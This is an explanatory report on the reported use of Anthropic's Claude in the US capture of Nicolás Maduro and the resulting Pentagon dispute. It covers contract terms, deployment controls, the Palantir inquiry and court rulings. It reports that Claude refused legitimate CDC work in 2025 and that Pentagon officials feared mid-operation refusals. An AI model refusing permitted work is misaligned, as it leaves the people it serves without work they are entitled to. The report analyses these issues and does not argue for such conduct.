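# The reported use of Claude in the US capture of Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

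## How did the US military come to use Claude, and on what terms?

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro and his wife. The next month, news outlets reported that the military had used Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, in the operation. Officials then said that an Anthropic executive had asked about that use in a way that suggested disapproval, which Anthropic denied. This made worse an existing dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) over the limits Anthropic sets on military use of its models. At the end of February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic went to two courts and got opposite results.

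Anthropic develops AI models and campaigns for AI safety, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written at length about the technology's risks. Its model, Claude, is a large language model, which learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and can then write, analyze documents or produce code. Given tools, it can also carry out tasks without step-by-step direction. Palantir sells data analysis software and took early funding from the CIA's venture capital arm. *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense'* (Mathews, 2026) describes Palantir as a key software provider for the Pentagon and the main channel through which the department has used Claude.

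That channel opened in November 2024, according to a March 2026 ruling in one of Anthropic's lawsuits, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Anthropic supplies the model and Palantir's software runs it. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs," Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told Mathews. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security users. The Pentagon also gets Claude Gov through partner companies' platforms. Claude Gov can analyze documents marked "Top Secret".

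Over the same period, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 Claude gained the highest cloud security certification for unclassified and controlled unclassified work. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to build AI into the department's work more widely. Throughout, the terms of use contained the restrictions that the Pentagon later rejected.

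By early 2026 Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, as Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok ran only on unclassified ones. Anthropic's *Complaint* (2026) makes the same point but qualifies it with "reportedly". *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the Pentagon's uses of Claude. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior official conceded that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialized government work. The concession carries some weight because the same official was threatening to drop Anthropic.

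### What the contracts allowed

Anthropic's public usage policy, the contract terms restricting how customers use Claude, would have ruled out a good deal of military work. The *Usage Policy* (2024), in force when the Palantir partnership began, barred users from producing or designing weapons and other systems "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life". It also barred tracking people's location or communications without their consent, and listed "battlefield management applications" as an example. A revised version, announced in Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, took effect in September 2025 and so applied to ordinary customers at the time of the January 3 operation. The text on ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* page, which tracks changes to the document, contains a weapons ban in much the same words.

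Since at least June 2024, the policy has also allowed exceptions. Anthropic can sign contracts with certain government customers "that tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. The clause remains in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* of November 2026, which is more explicit about weapons than earlier versions and mentions targeting and fire control.

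Anthropic used this freedom cautiously at first. Its 2024 announcement *Expanding access to Claude for government* allowed selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as spotting covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. It kept the bans on designing or using weapons and on "malicious cyber operations".

The Pentagon's terms were looser than Anthropic's public usage policy. By January 2026 they permitted foreign intelligence analysis, certain kinds of intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling that decided the California case without a trial. They had prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans throughout, and these two restrictions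 are at the center of the dispute. Other limits probably remained in January, because Anthropic offered during the contract talks to give up most of its restrictions and keep these two. A use of Claude in the Maduro operation could therefore have broken the public policy without breaking the Pentagon's terms.

### What Anthropic can do once the Pentagon has the model

Much of the later argument turned on whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude in the middle of a military operation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out how deployment works:

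1. Anthropic trains a model and hands it to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Its part in the deployment ends there.
2. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test the model before anyone approves it for operational use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behavior with baselines and with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, though it responds to feedback.
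3. Once in place, the model is static. It does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot get into it, alter it or shut it down.
4. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon types into it. Claude Gov does have a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.
5. Anthropic cannot patch the model as a software company patches a program. It has to train a new one to replace the old, and the Pentagon tests that one too before deciding whether to use it.

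Anthropic has no technical barrier that would stop the Pentagon from breaking the usage policy, and no direct way of noticing if it did. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that nobody could say whether Anthropic's red lines were enforceable without knowing which type of contract applied. It pointed out that under an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible form of government contract, the guardrails and the means of settling disputes are whatever the parties negotiated.

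These technical facts come from sworn declarations by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. Their account deserves some suspicion because Anthropic has an interest in the case. However, the government had every reason to contradict it in the California case but offered no evidence against it, and the court treated it as undisputed. Anthropic told a federal appeals court in Washington the same thing in April, saying it had no "kill switch", as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026).

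In February, two unnamed sources had given Axios conflicting accounts. One said that Anthropic had visibility into the Pentagon's use of Claude and was confident that the military was following its policy. The other doubted that the company could see enough to be comfortable with every use. The declarations are better evidence than either remark, but they rule out only direct visibility. Anthropic could still learn some things by asking a partner such as Palantir.

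Anthropic also shapes a model's behavior during training, before delivery, and a model can refuse a request because of that training or other built-in safeguards, without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals of this general kind while using the ordinary commercial Claude, not Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The government repeatedly cited the incident in court. The incident shows that Claude can refuse legitimate government work, but the Pentagon had a version built for its needs and could test it for such refusals in advance.

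### The quarrel before the Maduro reports

Anthropic's limits were already irritating the administration in September 2025. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, drawing on a Semafor report, described law enforcement agencies that felt stifled by the company's rules on surveillance.

The dispute with the Pentagon began that autumn over GenAI.mil, a new platform meant to give the Pentagon's three million military and civilian personnel access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon opened talks with Anthropic about adding Claude, and told it to remove every usage restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which would let the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude for anything the law permits. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not two of them. From December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026, Amodei and Emil Michael,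 the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, argued over the terms by email and exchanged draft contract language.

Hegseth then made the demand general policy. In his AI strategy memorandum of January 9 (Department of War, 2026), he wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. The memorandum is mostly about speed, and it tells the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend).

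Later that month Hegseth gave a speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas. According to the Pentagon's account, Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he announced that Grok would join Gemini on GenAI.mil and promised, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." He named no company in that sentence, but news coverage at the time connected it with the Anthropic talks.

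Lawfare traces the conflict to the January memorandum, and Mathews dates the public feud from around January, while noting that the two sides disagree about what set it off. The court record puts the start earlier. The Pentagon had made its demand and was exchanging emails with Anthropic about it before the January 3 operation, so the Maduro affair did not create the disagreement, whatever it did to relations. The memorandum and the speech followed within weeks, before the press connected Claude with Maduro.

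### Why the Pentagon wanted the limits gone, and why Anthropic kept two

The Pentagon held that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. The US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes it as saying it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". In early February, Michael complained to the press about a company that sells AI to the department and then won't let it "do Department of War things". In one email, he asked Anthropic to simply trust the department and its principle of lawful use.

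A senior official also raised a practical complaint, telling Axios that there is considerable gray area around what counts as mass surveillance or a fully autonomous weapon. The official called it unworkable for the Pentagon to negotiate individual cases with Anthropic, or to find Claude unexpectedly blocking an application. A meeting on December 4 seems to have added to this worry. Michael later said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions. The court read this as an offer to loosen the terms by allowing exceptions, but an official thinking about a fast-moving operation could understandably see the required call as an obstacle.

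The Pentagon was also negotiating with Anthropic's rivals OpenAI, Google and xAI, and wanted them to accept the same clause before it brought them onto classified networks. xAI had reportedly agreed. If the Pentagon had made an exception for Anthropic, refusing the others the same exception would have been awkward.

Anthropic restricted the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei defines as those that choose and attack targets with no human involved, because it considered today's models too unreliable. He does not object to partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and he allows that fully autonomous ones may one day prove critical to national defense. But he says today's models make too many mistakes and lack the judgment of trained troops, so using them in such weapons would endanger soldiers and civilians. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make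 these systems more reliable, but Amodei says the Pentagon did not accept. Axios gives the example of an AI-enabled weapon that can bring down a swarm of drones almost instantly but has a small chance of firing on a civilian flight. Engineers cannot determine what a language model will do in every situation the way they can measure how much heat a metal will withstand.

The main argument for the surveillance restriction is about gaps in the law. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, and there are too many to go through by hand. Amodei argues that AI can automatically combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, across the whole population. If such surveillance is legal, he says, that is only because the law has not caught up. Anthropic also worried that Claude might gather more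 information about Americans than the user intended, and so break privacy law by accident.

This second argument directly challenges the "all lawful uses" clause. Better models could in time remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but they would make the surveillance problem worse. A promise to obey the law does not reassure someone who thinks the law has a gap. The Pentagon makes a serious point when it replies that elected governments, not companies, should fix the law, but the gap remains until they do.

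It is unclear how much the surveillance restriction would have limited the Pentagon. Karp, who favors giving the military "wide license" because China, Russia and Iran will build such tools regardless, told Mathews that the department was not planning to use these products inside the United States. Karp sells to the Pentagon, so he is not a neutral source, but if he was right, the Pentagon was refusing to rule out something it had no plan to do. Amodei said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, neither restriction had yet held up the military's use of Claude.

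## What was reported about Claude's use in the capture of Maduro?

The January 3 operation began at about 2 a.m. local time and lasted about two and a half hours. US forces bombed infrastructure across northern Venezuela to suppress air defenses, including several sites in Caracas, while another force attacked Maduro's compound in the city. The military took Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, to New York, where both pleaded not guilty to drug trafficking charges.

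Counts of the dead differ mostly because there are two figures for Venezuelan military deaths, 23 and 47. Two civilians also died, and Cuba's government said that 32 members of its military and intelligence agencies were killed. That makes 57 or 81 deaths, and the common estimate of about 80 fits the higher total. Venezuela's defense ministry put the total at 83, according to the Guardian summary in AInauten's *US military used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Venezuela raid, report says*. No Americans died, but seven US soldiers were injured.

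### The February reports

On February 13, the Wall Street Journal and Axios reported that the military had used Claude during the raid. Earlier coverage relevant to this dispute had not mentioned Claude. The Greek outlet To Vima republished the Journal's text, and Axios titled its story *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*. The Washington Post followed with a story while Anthropic and the Pentagon were still negotiating, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *After a deadly raid, an AI power struggle erupts at the Pentagon*.

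| Report | Sources | When the military used Claude | Palantir's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | "People familiar with the matter", number not given | In the operation, stage not given | Claude came through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir |
| Axios | Two sources "with knowledge of the situation" | "During the active operation, not just in preparations for it" | Unclear |
| Washington Post | One person familiar with the assault | "In preparation for" the raid | The military used Palantir technology as well as Claude |

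All of these sources are anonymous, and readers cannot tell whether they overlap. The Post's one source could also be one of Axios' two. The three reports are therefore not necessarily independent, but they are better evidence than the many stories that only repeated the Journal's claim. Méndez and Babu, writing for Reuters on February 13, said the news agency could not immediately verify the claim. Christou (2026) also credited the Journal in the Guardian article *US Military Used Anthropic's AI Model Claude in Venezuela Raid, Report Says*.

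The Axios and Post accounts are compatible, although they seem to disagree about when the military used Claude. The Post's source did not say that the military stopped using Claude once the raid began, and Axios' sources implied that it had also used Claude beforehand. Both outlets therefore give some support to the claim that the military used Claude to prepare for the raid. The claim that it used Claude during the raid rests mainly on Axios' two sources, because the Journal's wording could cover either stage.

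The reports are also technically plausible. Axios pointed out that the military does its most sensitive work, including communications during active operations, on classified systems, where Claude was the only model available. If a large language model helped with the classified part of the raid, it was very probably Claude. The Journal acknowledged that other AI tools might have handled unclassified tasks. Claude's availability does not show that anyone used a model that night.

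### Has any official confirmed it?

An Anthropic spokesman told the Journal that the company could not comment on whether Claude "was used for any specific operation, classified or otherwise", and added that every use had to comply with its policies. The Pentagon declined to comment to the Journal, and later to Fox News for its article *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid*. Palantir did not immediately respond to the Journal. These non-answers are weak evidence either way, since a company or government department might refuse to discuss a classified operation whether or not the reports were true.

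Unnamed officials talked more freely, but more about Anthropic's behavior than about Claude. A senior administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the military used its software in the raid, in a way that suggested the company might not approve "if it was". Taken literally, the remark does not confirm that the software was used. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, told Fortune on the record that the department was reviewing its relationship with Anthropic and needed partners willing to help troops "win in any fight" (Gioino, 2026, *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei's principled stand*). His statement did not address what Claude had done in Venezuela.

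Emil Michael came closest to acknowledging that Claude was used. On a March 6 episode of the All-In podcast, he described his alarm after learning of Anthropic's question to Palantir. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, quotes him worrying about what would happen if the software went down or refused a request in "the next fight like this one". The remark makes most sense if Claude was used in the capture, but he does not say so directly in the quoted remarks.

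A few days earlier, Michael had written a four-page memo, dated March 2 (the Michael memo), giving the Pentagon's reasons for designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that lets the department exclude a supplier. In it he complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology in "our warfighting systems" at a time of active military operations. This is an official, on-the-record statement that the military had used Claude in such systems, but it gives no place or date. If the memo and the podcast concern the same exchange with Palantir, which seems very likely, a named official has in effect linked Claude to the January 3 operation. But this is an inference from two statements, and no official appears to have made the link explicitly.

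The courts did not themselves say that Claude was used in Maduro's capture. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the episode the "Operation Incident" without identifying the operation or the contractor. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the September decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, refers in its introduction to "an ongoing overseas military operation". The opinion takes Maduro's name from press reports. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that Anthropic had put media reports about Palantir and the January 3 operation into the record, and that the judges described what those reports said.

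Some outlets nevertheless presented the ruling as proof. On September 29 the Colombian magazine Semana ran a story headlined *Confirman que Estados Unidos usó inteligencia artificial para capturar a Nicolás Maduro* (2026) ("They confirm that the United States used artificial intelligence to capture Nicolás Maduro"). In *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro*, Martinez (2026) relayed a White House correspondent's post saying that the court had confirmed Claude's involvement, but also reported that the judges had not specifically identified the operation and that Anthropic had supplied the press reports. Calling this confirmation is circular, because journalists reported the use in February, Anthropic filed their stories in court, the judges mentioned them, and other journalists then cited the judges.

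### What Claude did

Claude's role remains unknown. Axios said it could not confirm the precise role, and mentioned only that the military had used Claude in the past to analyze satellite imagery or intelligence. The Journal made a general remark that AI tools can do everything from summarizing documents to controlling autonomous drones. A quick reader could easily mistake either statement for a description of what Claude did in the raid.

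Court documents give a better idea of the ordinary work Claude did on classified systems. Martinez lists processing classified documents, summarizing threat assessments and translating intercepted material, all of which would have been useful in planning Maduro's capture. David Alandete, a White House correspondent whom Martinez cites, raised the possibility that Claude also tracked people or vehicles.

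Claude was at most one of several sources of help in the operation, and none of the February reports described it as decisive. In September 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, credited the agency's cyber operations with producing a "flawless intelligence picture" of the target. According to *CIA official touts agency's Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela's Maduro* (Matishak, 2026), Ellis said this had helped special forces locate Maduro and seize him within four minutes of landing. Someone might have used Claude to sort through the material that the CIA's hackers collected, but there is no public evidence of this.

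Retellings added details that the original reports lacked. The clearest case is Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026), a summary of the Wall Street Journal's story published four days later. It said the mission reportedly included "AI-enabled targeting" that helped with the bombing in Caracas. The summary seems to have joined two facts that the Wall Street Journal, in the syndicated text, reported without connecting: that the military had used Claude and that the mission had included bombing.

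The Wall Street Journal's story existed in more than one version, which is a small reason for caution. Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture* cites a passage about an Anthropic employee's question to Palantir that is missing from the version in To Vima. Another version could therefore have mentioned targeting. But Axios could not confirm Claude's precise role, and neither Axios nor the Post mentioned targeting by Claude.

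Asia Times' opinion piece *Anthropic endangers US national security* said that the mission reportedly used Maven, a military platform built by Palantir, and that Maven contained Claude for "data analysis and targeting". That would fit the Journal's claim about Palantir, but the Journal, Axios and the Post did not name Maven. *The Cost of Conscience*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributed to Axios a concern over Claude's use to "help plan and execute" the operation. That is more specific than Axios' February 13 story, whose sources said when the military used Claude but not what for.

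Targeting is a plausible guess for how Claude was used in Caracas in January. By March, Ma was reporting that the military was still using Anthropic's technology in the US war on Iran, where AI was helping troops identify potential targets quickly. But that later use is poor evidence of what Claude did in Caracas.

### Did the use break Anthropic's terms?

Many early stories suggested that Claude's reported use in the raid contradicted Anthropic's guidelines. The Journal noted that the guidelines forbid using Claude to facilitate violence, develop weapons or conduct surveillance, and Reuters and Fox News repeated the point. By that standard, almost any contribution to the raid looks like a breach, since even translating intercepted messages for a team about to storm a compound arguably facilitates violence. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told the Post that whatever a company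 gives the Pentagon is "likely going to be used to help kill people".

However, the stories described Anthropic's public policy, and the Pentagon had looser terms. Méndez and Babu were right that Anthropic's usage policies applied to the government, but the ban they cited came from the public rules. According to Martinez's summary of the court documents, the uses Anthropic had opened to the government included foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and even the design of weapons systems.

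Gioino makes a stronger case for a breach, writing that Anthropic had also banned "lethal" or "kinetic" military applications, so any direct involvement in gunfire during the raid would probably violate the terms. Gioino gives no source for this ban, but it may have existed, because a source told Axios in February that the policy then in force had limits beyond the two restrictions. The two restrictions alone therefore cannot show whether Claude's use broke the terms.

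But the same source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had complied in all cases. A source gave Fox News a similar assurance. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so its confidence depends on what its partners told it.

The Michael memo is better evidence. Michael described the use that Anthropic's leaders had questioned as "clearly permitted" under the terms of Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon's main contractor. He had a reason to say so, because questioning an obviously permitted use made Anthropic look more unreasonable. But Anthropic took much the same position. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the ban, that Anthropic had no objection to the use of its tools in that situation. Amodei had his own interest in calming a customer. Even so, the use was probably within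 the terms, since both sides treated it as acceptable while fighting over nearly everything else. However, the D.C. Circuit described a dispute over whether the contract barred the use, so the answer may have seemed less obvious to someone at the time.

Whether the terms allowed Claude's use is also a separate question from whether the operation was legal. The Trump administration justified the operation as law enforcement with military support, while UN officials and international law experts said it violated the UN Charter. The operation's legality would have decided whether Claude's use was allowed under the "all lawful uses" clause that the Pentagon wanted, but under the terms that applied in January, that depended on the task someone gave the model.

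If analysts used Claude to digest intelligence about Maduro's movements or to help hack Venezuelan networks, they were well within the Pentagon's terms. The ban on mass surveillance of Americans has no obvious bearing on the pursuit of a foreign leader in a foreign capital. Letting Claude choose and attack targets with no human involved would have broken the ban on lethal autonomous warfare, but none of the February reports alleged that. It is harder to judge a case in which officers asked Claude to suggest or rank sites to bomb and then made the decisions themselves. That would not be autonomous warfare, but it could have broken a ban on "kinetic" uses of the kind Gioino describes. The answer depends on what the officers asked Claude to do and exactly how the remaining restrictions were worded.

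## What did Anthropic ask Palantir, and why did the question anger the Pentagon?

The Wall Street Journal gave the mildest account of the Palantir inquiry. People familiar with the matter told the paper that, after the raid, an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir how the military had used Claude. SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* repeats this account, as does Pirate Wires (2026), a site that covers technology and politics. Nothing in SAN's summary indicates that the employee disapproved of anything.

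The unnamed administration official who complained to Axios on February 13 gave a harsher account, saying that Anthropic had asked *whether* the military had used its software. The official added that the Pentagon should rethink its partnership with any company that "would jeopardize the operational success of our warfighters in the field". Asking whether the military used Claude sounds more like checking up on a customer than asking how, since someone who asks how already knows that the military used it and may only want to learn how well the model worked.

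A Pentagon official, also unnamed, told Fox News that the exchange was between two executives. The Palantir executive reported it to the Pentagon because he was "alarmed" at the implication that Anthropic might disapprove.

Albergotti (2026) reported in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, an article for the news site Semafor, that Palantir holds regular check-ins with Anthropic. At one of these, soon after the raid, an Anthropic official discussed the operation with a senior Palantir executive, who "gathered from the exchange" that Anthropic disapproved. Albergotti got at least part of this account from a senior defense official, and also reported that Claude had appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the capture. The account helps Anthropic a little, because two companies that supply a product together would naturally discuss a major recent deployment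 at a routine meeting, and because the disapproval is the Palantir executive's inference.

Emil Michael spoke on the record to Pirate Wires on March 5, calling the exchange the real "trigger point" in the contract talks. He accused Anthropic of "trying to get classified information". He said the company had implied that the military might be violating its terms, and that "they may pull that software at any time or put a guardrail in".

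The Journal reported that an employee had asked a question, which Michael described as an implied threat to shut down a military operation. Michael was repeating a Palantir executive's account, and the unnamed officials probably were too. Fox News could not reach Palantir for comment, and none of these stories includes the company's own account, so the public knows of the executive's alarm only through Pentagon officials.

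The accusation about classified information is hard to assess. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance did not by itself entitle anyone at the company to the details of an operation. Michael did not say what the executive was cleared to know, or whether Palantir disclosed any classified information. The Michael memo was written three days before the interview, and its passage about the exchange does not include the accusation.

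### How Anthropic answered

In its first denial, Anthropic told Axios that it had not discussed the use of Claude for specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners, "including Palantir, outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". A spokesperson told Fox News that the company's talks with the Pentagon concerned autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, not current operations. When Albergotti asked Anthropic about the check-in story, a spokesman called it "false" and said the company had not expressed concerns to partners outside routine technical discussions.

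With that exception, the denial, read literally, does not rule out that an Anthropic employee asked Palantir about the raid during a technical discussion, which is close to what the Journal reported. The denial mainly contradicts the officials' claim that Anthropic signaled disapproval.

Hegseth met with Dario Amodei on February 24, with Michael present, and gave Anthropic a deadline to drop its limits. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, Hegseth brought up the claim that Anthropic had taken concerns about the raid to Palantir. Amodei denied that the company had raised concerns or even brought up the raid beyond standard operating conversations. Hegseth said he would not let a company object to individual uses of its product.

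Two days later, Amodei said publicly that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations". His private assurance that Anthropic had no objection to the use in question probably came at the February 24 meeting, because the US District Court for the Northern District of California took its account of the assurance from a declaration that also describes that meeting. Amodei's statements in late February cannot show what a colleague meant in an earlier conversation, but he did tell the Pentagon the company's position.

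### Why a question caused so much alarm

According to Ma, Michael said on the All-In podcast that he had told Hegseth he feared a failure or refusal in the next such operation would put troops at risk. He said it was a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders, who saw that they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

Michael already had a low opinion of how Anthropic would behave in an emergency. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that in early December Amodei outraged him with an answer to a hypothetical question about hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. That exchange was probably behind Michael's complaint about having to call Anthropic for exceptions, and he told Pirate Wires that the scenario left 90 seconds to act. Anthropic called that account "patently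 false", and Michael replied that 20 people in the room could confirm it. Whoever is right, if Michael remembered the meeting that way, he could easily have taken a question about Venezuela as another sign that Anthropic would be unhelpful in an emergency.

In January the Pentagon had only one model on its classified systems, so it depended on Anthropic, which made it. Anthropic set limits on the model's use beyond those in law, trained it to follow principles the company chose, and now seemed curious about how the military had used it in combat. The chance of trouble in any one operation might be small, but if it happened during a raid, soldiers would have no other model to switch to and no time to argue with a supplier. This argument does not assume that Anthropic was hostile or that it disapproved of the raid.

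Anthropic could also disrupt the military's use of Claude without a hidden off switch, by building a new guardrail into its next model or telling Palantir that some use broke the contract. Military planners told Albergotti they feared something like the second case, in which they might rely on a company such as Palantir and then find out during an operation that a supplier's rule stopped them from using the tool. Albergotti cites the precedent of Elon Musk, who reportedly cut off Starlink, his satellite internet service, during a Ukrainian operation because he feared escalation.

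CDR Salamander (2026), in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, compares Anthropic's terms with the "national caveats" that governments attached to their troops in Afghanistan. The blogger, who helped plan operations around such caveats in Kabul, gives the example of a district where only 100 of the 2,500 allied soldiers could take part in combat missions. The comparison helps explain the Pentagon's frustration, but planners in Afghanistan knew the caveats in advance, while Michael feared a limit that would appear only once the fighting had started.

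But asking about a past operation does not obstruct the next one. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the federal appeals court in Washington, states that the Michael memo "points to no actual attempt by Anthropic to disrupt military operations". It also states that Anthropic had never used its usage policy to control a customer, and that the company had offered contract language giving up any operational veto. Anthropic could not have halted a raid in progress, because it has no access to deployed models.

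The lawyers added that a company planning sabotage would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and stayed in the supply chain. This answers the charge of secret sabotage well, but it is a weaker answer to Michael's more reasonable worry that Anthropic might openly refuse on principle. A company willing to lose its Pentagon contract over two restrictions could plausibly do that. But the two restrictions were written down, so the Pentagon could plan around them.

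It is also unclear how much an operation would suffer without Claude. Based on conversations with people at Palantir, Albergotti estimates that language models make up 10% to 20% of a typical custom application, and he thinks Claude played no meaningful role in seizing Maduro. Michael evidently thought the military needed Claude more than that. The percentage doesn't settle much, because even a small part of a system can matter at a bad moment.

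The Pentagon's later conduct is harder to reconcile with Michael's fear. US forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran, which began on February 28. In a Senate exchange published by his office, Senator Mark Kelly asked Michael how the department could leave troops with a product that might refuse in the middle of a fight. Michael answered that the Pentagon had stopped all updates from Anthropic and frozen the code. Freezing the code keeps out new guardrails, but it doesn't remove refusals already trained into the model. The Pentagon either thought that risk was tolerable for a few months or had no choice, and having no choice would support Michael's point about dependence.

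To reduce the Pentagon's dependence on one supplier, Michael sought others. He told the podcast that he had contacted OpenAI, which reached a deal, and that xAI had also come onto classified systems. He said he wanted Google there too, with all the companies on the same terms. "I need redundancy," he said. He conceded that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" partly because its rivals had been slower to send engineers to work with customers. The Pentagon would have needed that redundancy even if nobody at Anthropic had mentioned Venezuela, because any single model can fail.

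### What the court papers added

The Michael memo says Anthropic's risk level rose in steps as the company first insisted on terms stricter than the law, then supposedly demanded an "approval role" in operational decisions, then turned hostile in the press. Michael's last complaint was that Anthropic's "leadership" had questioned the military's use of Claude, which he said had "even further compounded" this "hostile posture".

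In a sworn declaration of March 17, Michael explained that by "leadership" he had meant one unnamed Anthropic executive, who had made a comment to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational support software. According to Bot Mutiny, Michael also wrote that the episode "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working".

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found little support for this. The record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the job, the law, morality, or something else. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use. Lin quotes him as saying that Anthropic questioned the "propriety" of the use, which suggests a legal or moral concern, but that is his word for a remark he apparently knew only second-hand.

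Lin's order does not name Maduro or Palantir when it describes the incident, but the January 3 operation in Venezuela is by far the most likely match, based on Michael's interviews and the timing. Amodei gave his assurance before the ban of February 27, so the incident must have happened before the war with Iran, which began two days before the date on Michael's memo. Michael's phrase about active military operations therefore cannot refer to that war.

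In the Washington case, Anthropic filed press reports which said it had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in Maduro's capture. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the judges also noted Anthropic's suggestion that the episode reflected a misunderstanding. In February a spokesman had called Albergotti's account "false". Calling the episode a misunderstanding is a softer position, because it implies that someone said something that could be misread.

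The D.C. Circuit majority went further than the California record by describing a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an "ongoing" operation. There is little sign of that dispute in the statements of Michael and Amodei, who both treated the use as acceptable. The judges may have had more evidence, because Anthropic and the Pentagon exchanged further papers about this designation between March and June. The word "ongoing" is also odd, because the Journal, Albergotti and Michael all place the exchange with Palantir after the raid, when a question could no longer have put that mission at risk.

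### What is agreed and what is disputed

Neither side denies that people at Anthropic and Palantir routinely talk to each other about Claude, or that Palantir told the Pentagon about one of these conversations. Nobody says that Anthropic blocked anything.

The tone of the exchange is the hardest thing to establish, because neither executive has spoken publicly. The Palantir executive had less obvious reason than the Pentagon to exaggerate, and he was worried enough to report a business partner to their shared customer. That is some evidence that he heard disapproval, though he may have mistaken curiosity for disapproval.

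Anthropic had an innocent reason to ask. It told Axios that it works closely with partners to make sure customers follow its policies, and it had few ways to do that without asking those partners. Michael told Pirate Wires that the terms he found when he took over the Pentagon's AI work in August had banned using Claude to plan strikes with missiles or bombs. If that ban was still in force in January, Anthropic had a fair reason to ask whether Claude had helped plan a raid that included bombing. The use could still have been permitted, as Michael wrote in his memo, if Claude had done something else that night. But a question about compliance is not "strictly technical", so this explanation would fit poorly with Anthropic's denial.

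The two sides would probably disagree about what the exchange meant even if they had a transcript. Michael worries that a supplier that asks about one operation may try to stop the next. Anthropic answers that it had never tried to stop one. An official responsible for troops has reason to worry before a supplier does anything, but that worry would better justify finding a second supplier than treating the first as an enemy.

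## How did the dispute become a government ban, and what did the courts decide?

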